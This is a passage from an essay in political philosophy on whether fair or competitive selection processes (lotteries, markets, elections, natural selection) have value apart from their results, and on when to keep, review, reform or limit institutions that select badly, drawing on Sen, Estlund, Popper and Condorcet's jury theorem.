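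Preferring a lottery can mean giving up years of life. If Ann would live ten years with the kidney and Ben nine, tossing a coin instead of giving it to Ann would lose half a year of life on average, and some doctors might still do it. If Ben would live only a week, the toss would lose about five years, and hardly any doctor would do it. Perhaps a fair chance is worth more than half a year of life but less than five. Or perhaps Ben's claim is weaker when he would benefit so little, and a fifty-fifty toss would no longer be fair.

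The kidney goes to somebody who needs it, so the result is hardly bad. A case with a worse result reached an American court in 1842. The ship *William Brown* had sunk after hitting an iceberg, and the crew of an overloaded longboat had thrown more than a dozen passengers into the sea. At the trial of one of the sailors, the judge told the jury that when there was time to choose, the fair way was to draw lots. If the crew had drawn lots, just as many people would have died, but the crew would have treated everyone in the draw as having an equal claim to stay in the boat. Anyone who agrees that this would have been less bad accepts that a process can have value even when its result is terrible.

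This value is narrow, though. Drawing lots would have been fair because nothing about the passengers affected who drew the short straw, whereas every competition has a selection criterion. A competition may be fair in another way, for instance by applying the same test to everyone, but its supporters can't defend it by appealing to the kind of fairness a lottery has.

### What belongs to a result?

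A defender of State Dominance can reply that the table describes the outcomes incompletely. Bradley and Stefánsson report that philosophers such as John Broome would include how the kidney was allocated. In the top row, Ann or Ben then gets the kidney by a fair procedure, and in the bottom row Ann gets it because the doctor picked her. These outcomes differ, so the doctor can prefer the coin toss without violating the principle.

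Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, allows such descriptions in the general theory of choice. He says preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it, and he calls this "process significance". In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted to take it if the host insisted, but would not rush to grab it. The guest would end up in the same chair in both cases, so someone who looked only at the seating would find the guest's behaviour inconsistent. Sen calls the final seating the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, and the guest ranks comprehensive outcomes consistently.

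Counting a result's history as part of the result blurs the first premise of the dilemma, which says that people who welcome a competitive future value competition either for its results or for itself. Someone could then value competition entirely for its results and still care whether the winner won fairly. But the dilemma remains. In the formula for valuing both, *V* = *R* + *kP*, *V* is the same whether or not the process term counts as part of the result, so people who welcome a competitive future still have to say how much a fair history is worth when the culmination outcome is dreadful.

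Fuller descriptions can also make the theory too permissive. A man who picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple looks inconsistent, but he could claim that an apple chosen over a pear is a different thing from an apple refused for a plum. If every such difference counts, nobody can be inconsistent. So we need a reason to include some facts about history and leave out others. In the kidney case, the reason is that Ann and Ben have equal claims. A supporter of a competitive future who wants to include "won in open competition" in the description of the outcome also needs a reason beyond the description itself.

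Bradley and Stefánsson add that it isn't obvious how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that standard decision theory requires people to rank options that pair any outcome with any state of the world. One of these options would give Ann the kidney "by a fair lottery" whether the coin lands heads or tails, which makes no sense.

### The order of a market

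A more radical defence would deny that a market has a result anyone could judge apart from the process. *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a short 1982 note by the economist James Buchanan, responds to an essay by Norman Barry. Barry had remarked that the unplanned order people produce looks like the work of an all-knowing designer. Buchanan thought this common comparison conceded the argument. If a designer could in principle produce the same allocation by decree, the market is only one means to it, and another may turn out to be better.

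Economists who compare the market's results with a designer's assume that people come to market with a complete ranking of everything they might trade. A designer who knew all the rankings and the available resources could work out what people would end up with. Buchanan denies that people have such rankings beforehand. A woman who goes out for onions and comes home with a lamp didn't know she would prefer the lamp, because she made up her mind at the stall. An economist can describe her afterward as if she had been following a ranking, but she produced that ranking by choosing. Buchanan concludes that, unless people lack free will, even an omniscient designer could not duplicate the results of voluntary exchange, because the market's order does not exist apart from the trading that produces it.

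Some philosophers would say that an omniscient being could foresee free choices. But even if Buchanan is right that nobody could know the allocation in advance, anyone can look at it when the market closes and ask whether it is good. The woman has her lamp, and perhaps the onion seller has sold nothing and can't pay his rent. Similarly, nobody could have written down a conversation between two friends before they had it, but it can still be dull or cruel.

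Buchanan has a good objection to the standard economists call efficiency, if it measures the market against rankings that didn't exist before anyone traded. His objection doesn't apply to an observer who asks whether people have enough to eat. He presents his note as distinguishing process criteria from end-state criteria, but he also wants economists to stop treating markets as means. Defining the order by its process can't give them a reason to stop, just as defining "good" as "selected" gave nobody a reason to look forward to a competitive future. The reason would have to be that voluntary exchange is valuable, which is close to Nozick's view.

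### The espresso machine

Nozick, Diamond and Buchanan all ask people to look at where a result came from. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives the standard reason for doubting that a result's origin can make it better. She writes about knowledge, which most philosophers consider better than a belief that merely happens to be true. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. Zagzebski asks why the source should matter once the belief is true. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability.

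She adds that reliability has no value of its own, since nobody wants a tap that drips reliably. Even if the machine is valuable for some other reason, that value doesn't pass to the espresso, which tastes the same whether the machine is beautiful brass or ugly.

The analogy works against people whose reason for valuing competition is that it usually picks well. When the publisher's critics choose a dull poem, their good record doesn't make the poem any better. If only the quality of the winner matters, their record also doesn't make that year's award any better than if an incompetent panel had chosen the same poem.

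Zagzebski's argument is much less of a problem for the retired poet, because it concerns whether a good source improves its product, and she allows that a source may have independent value. Someone who enjoys watching the brass machine make coffee has a better morning, even though the coffee tastes the same. The poet likewise thinks that the fair contest made the year better, but not the poem.

Zagzebski also allows that a cause can sometimes give value to its effect, when the two have an internal connection, as a motive has with an act. Helping a stranger out of kindness is better than doing the same thing to impress a rival, because the kindness is part of the act. In her own solution, knowing is related to the knower as an act is to its agent, not as espresso is to a machine, so the knower gets credit for reaching the truth. Similarly, a climber who reaches a summit on foot has achieved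 something that a helicopter passenger has not. Some results of competition are achievements of this kind, and if a competitive future contained many of them, their history would be part of their value. But this requires agents who try to do something and deserve credit for it. Skill can also make things worse, and few people think a massacre is better because it was difficult to organise.

### Why the next cup matters

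In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) defend reliabilism by appealing to the future results of a reliable process. A reliable machine that makes a good cup of coffee today will probably make another tomorrow if it stays in the kitchen, while an unreliable machine that made today's cup by luck will probably make a worse one. Having the reliable machine is therefore better, even though today's cups taste the same.

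They apply the same reasoning to a driver on the way to Larissa, the Greek town Plato used to raise the original problem. The road forks twice, and the driver relies on a navigation system. At the first fork, the system gives the correct direction, either because it is reliable or by chance. The driver has a true belief in both cases, but a driver with a reliable system is more likely to get the second turn right.

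Suppose the reliable espresso machine makes a good cup nine times in ten, the unreliable one makes a good cup three times in ten, and a good cup is worth 10 points. Tomorrow's cup is then worth 9 points on average from the first machine and 3 from the second. The difference of 6 points is the extra value of having the reliable machine, and it comes entirely from future coffee. If the owner is about to leave the country for good, the difference is zero. At least on this account, then, the value that Goldman and Olsson find in a reliable process is instrumental. This value is the publisher's reason for keeping her panel of critics, but it doesn't benefit the retired poet.

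They are explicit that this extra value depends on four conditions, which usually hold in everyday life:

- The same type of problem comes up again.
- The method is still available when it does.
- People who have used the method without trouble tend to use it again.
- A method that is reliable in one situation is also reliable in similar ones.

An annual poetry prize meets all four. A contest to settle the long-term future could easily fail three of them. It may happen only once. Its winner may end competition, so the method is no longer available. And conditions may change so much that a process with a good record starts picking badly, as in Huxley's example of the lichens.

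Goldman and Olsson have a second reply, which Goldman prefers. They think people can come to value something for its own sake after first valuing it as a means, a process they call "value autonomization". Money usually brings satisfaction, so people treat having money as good even when a particular banknote never buys anything. Similarly, people may first have valued kindness because it tends to produce helpful acts, but they now consider a kind motive good even when the help goes wrong, and they think a helpful act is better when kindness motivated it. Perhaps reliable ways of forming beliefs have acquired independent value in the same way.

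This may well be how the retired poet came to love contests. If he grew up reading good poems that had won prizes, his fondness for the poems could have spread to the contest and stayed there after the poems got worse. But Goldman and Olsson concede that autonomization doesn't always happen. Aspirin usually relieves headaches, yet nobody thinks relief from aspirin is better than a headache going away by itself. Goldman and Olsson also describe autonomization as a psychological hypothesis about how people assign value, so it can explain the poet's attitude without establishing whether anyone else should share it. A miser comes to love money in much the same way, and he has probably made a mistake. It is harder to say whether the poet has, because people go on admiring fair contests after thinking carefully about them.

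Another reliabilist, Sanford Goldberg, in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appeals to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, or facts about how things could have been, rather than to later results. Similarly, a runner who won a hard series of races would probably have won on a wet day too, unlike a lucky winner, and this is true of the runner whether or not there is another race. But this is no comfort when the winner is bad, because a cruel way of life that would have won under almost any conditions is a worse threat than one that won by a fluke.

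### Whom could natural selection treat fairly?

Most of the arguments for process so far rely on facts about people. Nozick's fans had rights over their quarters and agreed to part with them, Ann and Ben had equal claims to the kidney, and Buchanan's traders made real choices. Nothing like this is true of natural selection. Reindeer have not agreed to compete with each other to avoid being caught by a wolverine, and the wolverine breaks no rule by catching the slowest.

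Impartiality is valuable in a judge because she could have been partial and because the people in front of her are owed a hearing. The same physical laws apply to every reindeer, but that doesn't make nature fair. Those laws apply to rockfalls too, and nobody thinks that a rockfall treats the people underneath it fairly.

Genetic inheritance works like a fair lottery. People carry two copies of most genes and pass on one to each child, and either copy is normally equally likely to be passed on. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting both faulty copies and developing the disease. It would be strange to console the parents of a sick child by pointing out that the lottery was fair. It would probably have been worse if a doctor had deliberately picked the embryo with the disease, because the doctor would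 have wronged someone. Nobody is wronged when a child inherits the disease by chance, but that doesn't mean anybody has been treated fairly. Equal chances seem to matter when somebody is distributing a good among people who have claims to it.

A market can have some of the value of a fair procedure, because a sale needs the agreement of both the buyer and the seller. But a baker whose customers leave for a cheaper shop has not agreed to lose them. Nozick would say, correctly, that the baker never had a right to their custom. The loss therefore wrongs nobody, though the baker still didn't consent to it. People also start with very different amounts of money, often for reasons that would fail Nozick's own test for just transfers, and a worker with no savings may accept terms that a richer person would refuse. How much of a fair procedure's value a market has will therefore depend on its rules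 and on the resources people bring to it.

The same is true of competition between ways of life. In the example of types A and B, B replaced A because B families had more children. Suppose instead that A's members had visited B, liked what they saw and joined. B's share could have risen from 1 to 99 per cent along the same path, but the converts would have chosen B, although children raised as Bs would not have chosen it in either case. Someone who values consent therefore has more reason to respect the change by conversion, as long as nobody forced or deceived the converts.

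Hanson's colonists do rather badly by this standard, because their only rule is first come, first served, and nobody in a later generation agreed to the race. Colonists could agree on better rules, including rights that every competitor had to respect, and a contest under those rules might have procedural value. But part of that value would come from the agreement, and the colonists would need some way to enforce the rules.

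### Variety, discovery and freedom

The best reply for someone who welcomes a competitive future is that an open contest contains things that are good for their own sake, whoever wins. The most plausible examples are variety, discovery and freedom. This reply doesn't depend on fairness, and some of these goods, unlike fairness, might also exist in nature.

Variety is the easiest value to find in a process. Many people would think it a loss if a forest with ten thousand kinds of beetle came to have only one, even if the total number of beetles stayed the same and no human ever visited. But selection by itself tends to reduce variety. If type B is replacing type A, two members of the population picked at random differ in type about 2 per cent of the time when A makes up 99 per cent. This rises to 50 per cent when the types are equally common, then falls back to 2 per cent when B reaches 99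 per cent, and keeps falling towards zero. Variety lasts only if something keeps adding new types or if rare types have some advantage. McShea thinks that diversity tends to increase even without selection. So a person who loves variety has good reason to want experiments and isolated places where odd things can survive, and less reason to want one of the competitors to win.

Discovery may also be worth having for itself. A mathematician can be glad to have learned that a conjecture is false, even though she had hoped to prove it. Hayek defends competition as a useful way to uncover hidden facts, but someone could add that finding things out is good even when the facts are unwelcome. In a market, people learn what others want and what they themselves can make. It is less clear that evolution discovers anything. Biologists say that eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, but for most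 of that history nobody knew it. If discovery is valuable because an agent gets credit for reaching a truth, as on Zagzebski's account of knowledge, then that value requires agents who want to know. A contest between mindless machines might fill a galaxy with clever designs without anyone discovering any of them.

Freedom has the strongest claim to final value. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role. In several works, he compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. They eat equally little, but the first could have eaten and chose not to. Another test for the same value is to take away every option except the one a person would have chosen anyway. If options mattered only as a means to getting the best one, the person would lose nothing, but most people would feel they had lost something, even if they could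 not say exactly what.

If that is right, a future that people chose freely could contain something good even if they chose badly. This is probably the best argument that a process can have value of its own when its result is bad. But the good lies in having real options, and intense competition takes options away. Those at the front of Hanson's race soon have to live in the same way or fall behind. Bostrom's uploads, who can barely afford to exist, have hardly any choices left. Someone who values competition for the freedom in it should prefer a mild contest, in which people can lose and still live as they like. They also have a reason to object to a winner who closes the contest to everyone else, even if that winner is kind.

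## When should people keep an institution that has selected badly?

A town elects a treasurer who loses half of its savings. The residents could dismiss her, change how they elect treasurers, let someone overrule the voters, or stop electing treasurers. Her failure is a strong reason to dismiss her but a much weaker reason to give up elections, because she is only one result of a method that may still work better than any alternative.

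The philosopher Richard Arneson stresses in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) that anyone choosing a political system has to compare the available ones. A system with miserable results is still the right choice if every alternative would be even slightly worse. So finding a fault in democracy doesn't show that another system would be better, just as finding a fault in a market doesn't show that regulation would fix it.

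The town therefore needs to know how often elected treasurers fail and how often appointed ones would. It also needs to know whether electing treasurers has any value apart from who gets elected, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What is democracy worth?

Arneson (2004) argues in *Democracy is not intrinsically just* that only results matter. He takes a principle from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them, and applies it to political power. In his view, people have a right to a share of power exactly to the extent that giving it to them leads to the best consequences overall. He thinks nobody is born with a right to an equal say, just as nobles are not born with a right to rule.

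Arneson illustrates this with five people stranded on a steep mountain who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two are beginners. The beginners ask for an equal vote on the route, since a mistake would affect all five equally. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to a say that makes decisions worse and does serious, avoidable harm to others. He would say the same if a mistake meant only broken bones or an extra night in the cold.

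But the five people on the mountain all want to get down, and they know which of them can climb. Voters often disagree about goals as well as how to achieve them. Arneson acknowledges that a test of political knowledge could give more power to clever people with bad aims, and he says we have no idea how to test whether someone can recognise justice. He adds that experts might pass better laws and still leave people with worse lives, because having a vote may encourage public spirit. In practice he supports democracy because he thinks it works.

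There is some evidence for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites Amartya Sen's claim that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever suffered a substantial famine. It also reports that African Americans received many more benefits from the state after regaining the vote in 1965. Politicians who face elections have a reason to notice hungry or neglected voters. If they stopped noticing them, Arneson's reason for supporting democracy would weaken.

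Other philosophers think democracy also has value because it treats citizens as equals. Jeremy Waldron argues that when people disagree about matters they have to settle together, giving each an equal say respects everyone's point of view. One objection is that people disagree about which voting procedure to use. If they have to settle that by voting, they first need to vote on how to hold that vote, and so on without end.

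Thomas Christiano (not the Paul Christiano of the strategy-stealing assumption) starts from the fact that people are biased and often mistaken about one another's interests. If a wise minority ruled, everyone else would have to take its word that it was weighing their interests fairly, but people can see for themselves that they have an equal vote. Christiano calls this public equality, and in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* he says that democracy has intrinsic value because it realises public equality. He uses the same principle to limit what a majority may do. According to Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, Christiano also bases a guaranteed economic minimum and rights such as freedom of conscience and expression on it. On this view, the town's election kept its value even though the treasurer was a disaster, but it would lose that value if the winners took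 the vote away from the losers, or if the voters abolished elections.

Arneson replies to views of this kind by imagining mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with a permanent Protestant majority that passes laws to subordinate Catholics. Every Catholic can vote and speak freely, but the society is still rigidly hierarchical. Christiano could answer that such laws violate the equality that gives the majority its authority. It is less clear how he should respond if a minority keeps all its rights but is outvoted every time.

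*What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy* (2018) accepts that equality is an important reason to prefer elections to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but argues that it does not easily justify the wide discretion elected officials have between elections. The residents, for example, each had one vote for treasurer, but the treasurer alone decided where to put the money.

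David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) combines concern for results with concern for how a system treats people. He says that if democracy's value lay only in its fairness, we could replace elections with coin tosses. A toss is cheaper than a campaign and gives everyone equal influence, because nobody has any. Almost nobody would accept this change. We seem to want people's opinions to count partly because we expect those opinions to do at least somewhat better than chance.

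Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to everyone except those whose views disqualify them, such as people who believe that their race should rule the others. Reasonable people would not agree on which citizens were wise, so he doesn't conclude that the people with the best opinions should rule. To anyone who thinks they should, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, democracy has authority if it does better than chance and better than any other system that all reasonable people could accept, even though a system they could not all accept might be more accurate.

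Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent should still not unlock the cell after a proper trial, because juries are fairly good at finding the truth. If the court had drawn the verdict from a hat, the jailer would have much less reason to respect it. Estlund likewise thinks that people should usually pay a somewhat unjust tax if a well-functioning democracy imposed it. He accepts that there are limits but doesn't try to fix them exactly. On his view, voters who elect one bad treasurer keep their authority to choose the next, but they would lose it if there were good evidence that they choose no better than a coin toss.

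### The outvoted democrat

A person who defers to a vote she thinks was mistaken may seem to contradict herself. The philosopher Richard Wollheim set out the problem in a 1962 paper, "A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy". Suppose a town can afford a library or a swimming pool, but not both. A resident votes for the library because she believes the town ought to build it, but the majority votes for the pool. Since she is a democrat, she also believes the town ought to build whatever the majority chose. So she seems to believe both that the town ought to build the library and that it ought to build the pool.

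Wollheim distinguished direct from oblique principles. A direct principle judges a policy by its content, for example by how many children the library would help. An oblique principle picks out a policy by some other fact about it, such as that most people voted for it. He thought the resident's two beliefs were compatible because one rests on a direct principle and the other on an oblique one.

This may explain why she isn't confused, but it doesn't tell her what to do. It helps to separate what voters should have chosen from what officials should do after the vote. She can think that the library was the better choice and that the mayor would now be wrong to build it. Estlund's jailer is in the same position when he thinks the jury made a mistake but keeps the door locked.

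Suppose a town votes to build a pool, and a resident who wanted a library asks why she should go along with the result. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, defends one answer to this question, which is that everyone had an equal say and she would fail to respect their equality by disobeying. This is a good reason for her not to sabotage the pool, but not a reason to praise it or to stop campaigning for a library. Other reasons can also outweigh it. If the town had voted to drive out an unpopular family, she should help the family.

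The resident can also try to win the next vote, but someone who loses a contest over the long-term future may not be able to try again.

### Removing bad rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy largely because it lets people undo a bad choice. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule. People have answered "the wise", "the people" or "the workers", but any of these can rule badly. Popper proposed asking instead how people can organise their institutions to limit the damage bad or incompetent rulers do and, above all, to remove such rulers without violence.

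An institution that selects badly more often than another can still have the better record if it removes its bad choices sooner. Suppose one town appoints its treasurers for thirty years, and one in ten is bad. In the long run, it has a bad treasurer 10 per cent of the time. A neighbouring town elects its treasurers, and three in ten are bad, but the voters dismiss the bad ones after three years and keep the good ones for thirty. For every ten treasurers it elects, the neighbouring town gets 210 years of good service and 9 of bad, so it has a bad treasurer only about 4 per cent of the time.

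The neighbour's advantage depends on voters recognising bad treasurers and keeping good ones. If they dismissed everyone after three years, they would have a bad treasurer 30 per cent of the time. A treasurer can also do a lot of harm in three years, or make herself hard to remove. Peaceful removal is not much use if every replacement is as bad as the last. Popper gives the town a reason to keep elections after one disaster, but if it has dismissed five bad treasurers in a row, it should look closely at how it chooses them.

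### How majorities amplify accuracy and error

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that voting can make a group either much more accurate than its members or much less. In his jury theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. They vote for the one they believe is correct, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of eleven is right is

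$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

The chance that a majority of the eleven voters is right is the sum of the chances of exactly six correct votes, exactly seven, and so on up to eleven. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 25 per cent if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time. Adding more voters raises the first figure and lowers the second.

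| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The same procedure can work very well on one question and very badly on another. If a town's voters are worse than chance at judging treasurers, the town would do better to give them the candidates' past accounts than to get more people to vote, which won't improve the choice.

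When each voter is right only slightly more than half the time, majority voting improves accuracy less than people sometimes think. If a thousand people are each right 51 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is correct is only about 73 per cent, though Estlund writes that it is almost certain to be. With ten thousand voters the chance is about 98 per cent, not the 99.97 per cent that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives.

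Real voters also share their mistakes. If all eleven read the same newspaper and follow its advice, they are right exactly as often as the newspaper, so ten of the votes add no accuracy. Estlund adds that political choices often begin with more than two options, and the best may be eliminated before the final vote. He therefore doesn't base his case for democracy on the theorem.

Relying on Condorcet's jury theorem has another problem. If its conditions held in a large electorate whose members were each right more often than not, the majority would almost certainly be right. The outvoted resident who wanted a library would then have a strong reason to conclude that she had been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would require people to agree with the majority as well as obey it, leaving little room for a loyal opposition. She can keep her opinion partly because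 the conditions seldom hold.

The theorem also helps to show that one bad decision is weak evidence against a procedure that people had good reason to trust, but that a run of them soon becomes strong evidence. Suppose a club of eleven starts out 90 per cent confident that its members are each right 60 per cent of the time, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are each right only 40 per cent of the time. Its confidence should fall to about 75 per cent after one wrong decision, 49 per cent after two in a row, and 24 per cent after three.

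The club also needs a way to find out when its decisions were wrong. If the same members judge those decisions later with the same poor information, they may well conclude that the decisions were right.

### What should a market's failures teach us?

In a market, some bad results are part of the discovery that Hayek valued. If ten restaurants open on a street and six close, the closures are hard on the owners, but they show everybody what the neighbourhood won't pay for. Abolishing the market because of these failures would be like abolishing experiments because some hypotheses are false.

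This defence is weaker when customers can't tell what they have bought. Someone who eats a bad dinner knows it that evening and can go elsewhere tomorrow, but a bad pension may not be discovered for thirty years, and by then the firm that sold it may have driven out more honest rivals. Such a market still selects firms, but partly for their skill at hiding defects.

Hayek later extended his account to the rules of whole societies. According to Perote-Peña's *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* (2025), Hayek thought groups with more beneficial rules had thrived and displaced others through war or imitation. People often copied these rules without understanding why they worked. If Hayek is right, a custom may be useful in ways nobody can explain, so people should hesitate to discard it after a few bad results.

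Perote-Peña warns that someone could use this reasoning to defend any tradition that has survived, much as people once used Darwinism to justify eugenics. But Hayek himself wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that he did not claim that traditions selected in this way were necessarily good, any more than he claimed that cockroaches had moral value because they had lasted a long time. He claimed that modern civilisation could not feed its population without certain traditions, including private property. This argument is about consequences, so people can test it by asking what would happen without a particular rule.

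How an institution survived also matters. Law & Liberty's *Hayekian Sifting* considers four ways societies compete. War may favour states that are powerful but miserable to live in, as Sparta was for its serfs. Trade usually benefits both sides, so it is unclear what winning at it would mean. Imitation is more promising, but governing elites decide what to copy and may not put ordinary people's welfare first. *Hayekian Sifting* argues that competition for migrants is the best guide, because individuals choose where to live and have some idea of what is good for them. A country therefore has better evidence that its laws are good if they have lasted because people keep moving there than if they have lasted because it has a large army.

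### Changing the contest

If competition keeps selecting badly, people can change its rules before considering abolishing it, since different contests favour different qualities, as diving and swimming contests do. Markets and elections, for example, differ in whose agreement a competitor needs. An entrepreneur needs enough backers to go ahead, but *Form vs. substance in selection through competition* notes that no particular person has to be among them. If one supplier refuses, she can ask another.

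A baker might get rich selling a strange, sour loaf that three in ten people love and everyone else hates. A candidate for mayor with the same appeal can't go and find different voters, and would lose badly to someone whom most people found acceptable. The bakery market rewards pleasing a few people very much, while a two-candidate election rewards being tolerable to more than half, so someone who likes the winners of one shouldn't assume they would like the winners of the other. *Competition and Selection in Political Economy* allows that suitable institutions could make markets and elections select for similar qualities, but considers this less likely.

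Even small changes to the rules of an election can alter who wins. In *Electoral Rules and Political Selection*, Beath, Christia and colleagues (2016) tested this with a field experiment in Afghanistan, comparing elections with several single-representative districts to elections with one district that chose several representatives. They theorized that voters who expect their representative to bargain with others will choose someone with extreme views, even if that person is less competent, and that separate districts strengthen this temptation. Consistent with the theory, winners in the single large districts were better educated and had less extreme policy preferences. A village with separate districts that disliked its representatives would have been too quick to blame elections in general, since the district rules may have been at fault.

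People are often more patient with institutions they already like. *Democracy as a competitive discovery process* describes a polarised dispute in which defenders of markets worry about ignorant and opportunistic politicians, while critics of markets hope that democratic debate will correct the harm profit-seeking does. When either institution produces bad results, both sides could ask whether changing its rules would stop them.

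### When does overruling pay?

The town could also let somebody overrule a bad choice before it takes effect. Even a reviewer who usually recognises bad choices will reject some good ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 selections are bad. A reviewer catches 70 per cent of the bad ones, which is 7, and wrongly overturns 20 per cent of the 90 good ones, which is 18. Let *B* be the cost of leaving a bad result in place and *W* the cost of a wrongful reversal, and suppose that the review itself costs nothing. Review then pays only if

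$$7B > 18W, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{B}{W} > \frac{18}{7} \approx 2.6$$

Reversals do more good than harm only if a bad result is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a wrongful reversal. The reviewer is much more likely to overturn a bad choice than a good one, but good choices are nine times as common, so 18 of the 25 reversals are mistakes and only 7 correct a bad choice.

The answer changes a great deal with the numbers.

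| Bad selections per 100 | Share of bad ones caught | Share of good ones overturned | Review pays if *B*/*W* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 70% | 20% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 14 |

If an institution rarely selects badly, reviewing its choices is worthwhile only when the reviewer is very careful or the institution's mistakes do great harm. After a single shocking result, people may demand a review without asking how many good results the review would have stopped.

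A reviewer can be less accurate than the institution and still be worth having. In the original example, the voters choose well 90 times in 100. The reviewer judges correctly only 79 times, catching 7 of the 10 bad choices and approving 72 of the 90 good ones. If losing a good treasurer does the town one unit of harm and having a bad one does ten, the reviewer prevents 70 units of harm and causes 18.

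The calculation also depends on why democracy is valuable. Arneson would count only the results. Someone who thinks an equal vote is valuable in itself might add a harm *E* each time an unelected reviewer overturns the voters' choice, even a bad one. Review is then worthwhile only if 7*B* is greater than 18*W* + 25*E*. If *E* is half of *W*, a bad result has to be about 4.4 times as bad as a wrongful reversal, instead of 2.6 times. Estlund would also ask whether all reasonable citizens could accept the reviewer, which a good record of catching mistakes would not show.

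### Harm that nobody can undo

The harm from a bad result depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a wrongful reversal does the town 1 unit of harm, and a bad treasurer does 2 units for each term she serves. If voters always remove a bad treasurer after one term, she does 2 units of harm in total. That is less than 2.6 times the harm of a wrongful reversal, so the town should do without the reviewer and wait for the next election.

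If voters remove her only half the time at each election, she will serve two terms on average and cost 4, and review pays. More generally, if *q* is the chance of removing her at each election, the expected cost is

$$B = \frac{2}{q}$$

With these numbers, review becomes worthwhile once *q* falls below about 78 per cent. As *q* approaches zero, the expected harm grows without limit, and even an unreliable reviewer is worth having. Advance review and Popper's peaceful removal are therefore partly substitutes, and the case for checking winners before they take over is stronger when bad ones are harder to remove.

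This doesn't justify reviewing everything. Suppose the town could never undo 10 of the 100 selections, such as whether to sell its only reservoir, and one of these 10 is bad and would cause 50 units of harm. The other 90 include 9 bad ones that would cause 1 unit each, and any wrongful reversal also causes 1 unit. With the original reviewer, checking everything prevents 41.3 units of harm on average and causes 18, for a net gain of 23.3. Checking only the 10 selections that can't be undone prevents 35 and causes 1.8, for a net gain of 33.2. The town does best to leave the other 90 to the voters and correct their mistakes later.

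The town has to recognise irreversible choices in advance, which can be difficult. Selling a reservoir is obviously one, but appointing a new treasurer might look like an ordinary choice until she signs a fifty-year loan. Some harm is also permanent even if voters can dismiss the official responsible, such as deaths from an epidemic that a health minister ignored.

Wrongly overturning a decision can also do permanent harm. If a reviewer blocks a good vaccine during an epidemic, approving it a year later won't help the people who needed it then. A rule that blocks anything with a chance of permanent harm would be a mistake, because it doesn't account for the permanent harm that blocking can do.

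A power to delay choices is often a less harmful safeguard than a veto. The unelected British House of Lords can delay most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year but can't block them permanently. Suppose the town's reviewer can only delay a choice, and a mistaken delay does a quarter as much harm as a wrongful reversal. Even if the voters reconsidered only half of the bad choices she delayed, the delays would do more good than harm whenever a bad result was more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful reversal. And since the voters make the final decision, people who value an equal say have less to object to.

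The town also has to choose the reviewer, and it may choose badly. A reviewer with a job for life could start to reject anyone who threatened her position. If she overturned half the good choices while catching 7 of the 10 bad ones, keeping her would be justified only if a bad result did more than 6.4 times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. The residents would then need a way to remove her that didn't require her approval.

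## When should competition be limited?

The winner of almost any contest can try to prevent the next one. A reviewer whom nobody can remove has ended the competition for her own job. Voters can elect a president who cancels the next election, a firm can win enough customers to keep new rivals out, and one power could win a contest among civilisations and never allow another. People who want a selection process to continue therefore have a reason to limit it, whatever they think of the winner.

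### Voting for a tyrant

Popper's "paradox of democracy" is the possibility that a majority decides that a tyrant should rule. According to *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012), he described it in a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, along with two better-known paradoxes, that total freedom lets the strong suppress the weak and that unlimited tolerance leads to the disappearance of tolerance.

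French voters came close to such a decision. In December 1848 they elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte president with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution barred him from a second term in a row, so in December 1851 he seized power with the army's help, and he became emperor a year later. Voters approved both steps in plebiscites, though by then he had jailed or exiled many of his opponents.

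The case is awkward for anyone who thinks that whatever a majority wants is legitimate. If a majority in 1852 is entitled to an emperor, and a majority in 1860 wants to be rid of him, the same principle supports both the emperor and his removal. Popper avoided this problem because he valued democracy as a way to remove bad rulers without violence, and never based it on the majority's right to rule. On his view, a democrat obeys most majority decisions to keep democratic institutions working, so she can consistently resist a decision to abolish them. He admitted that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof.

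Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out that Popper's definition of democracy gives little help when some of those competing for office don't believe in it. If the current government would leave office after losing an election but its challengers would not, voters may get only one chance to remove a government.

### Militant democracy

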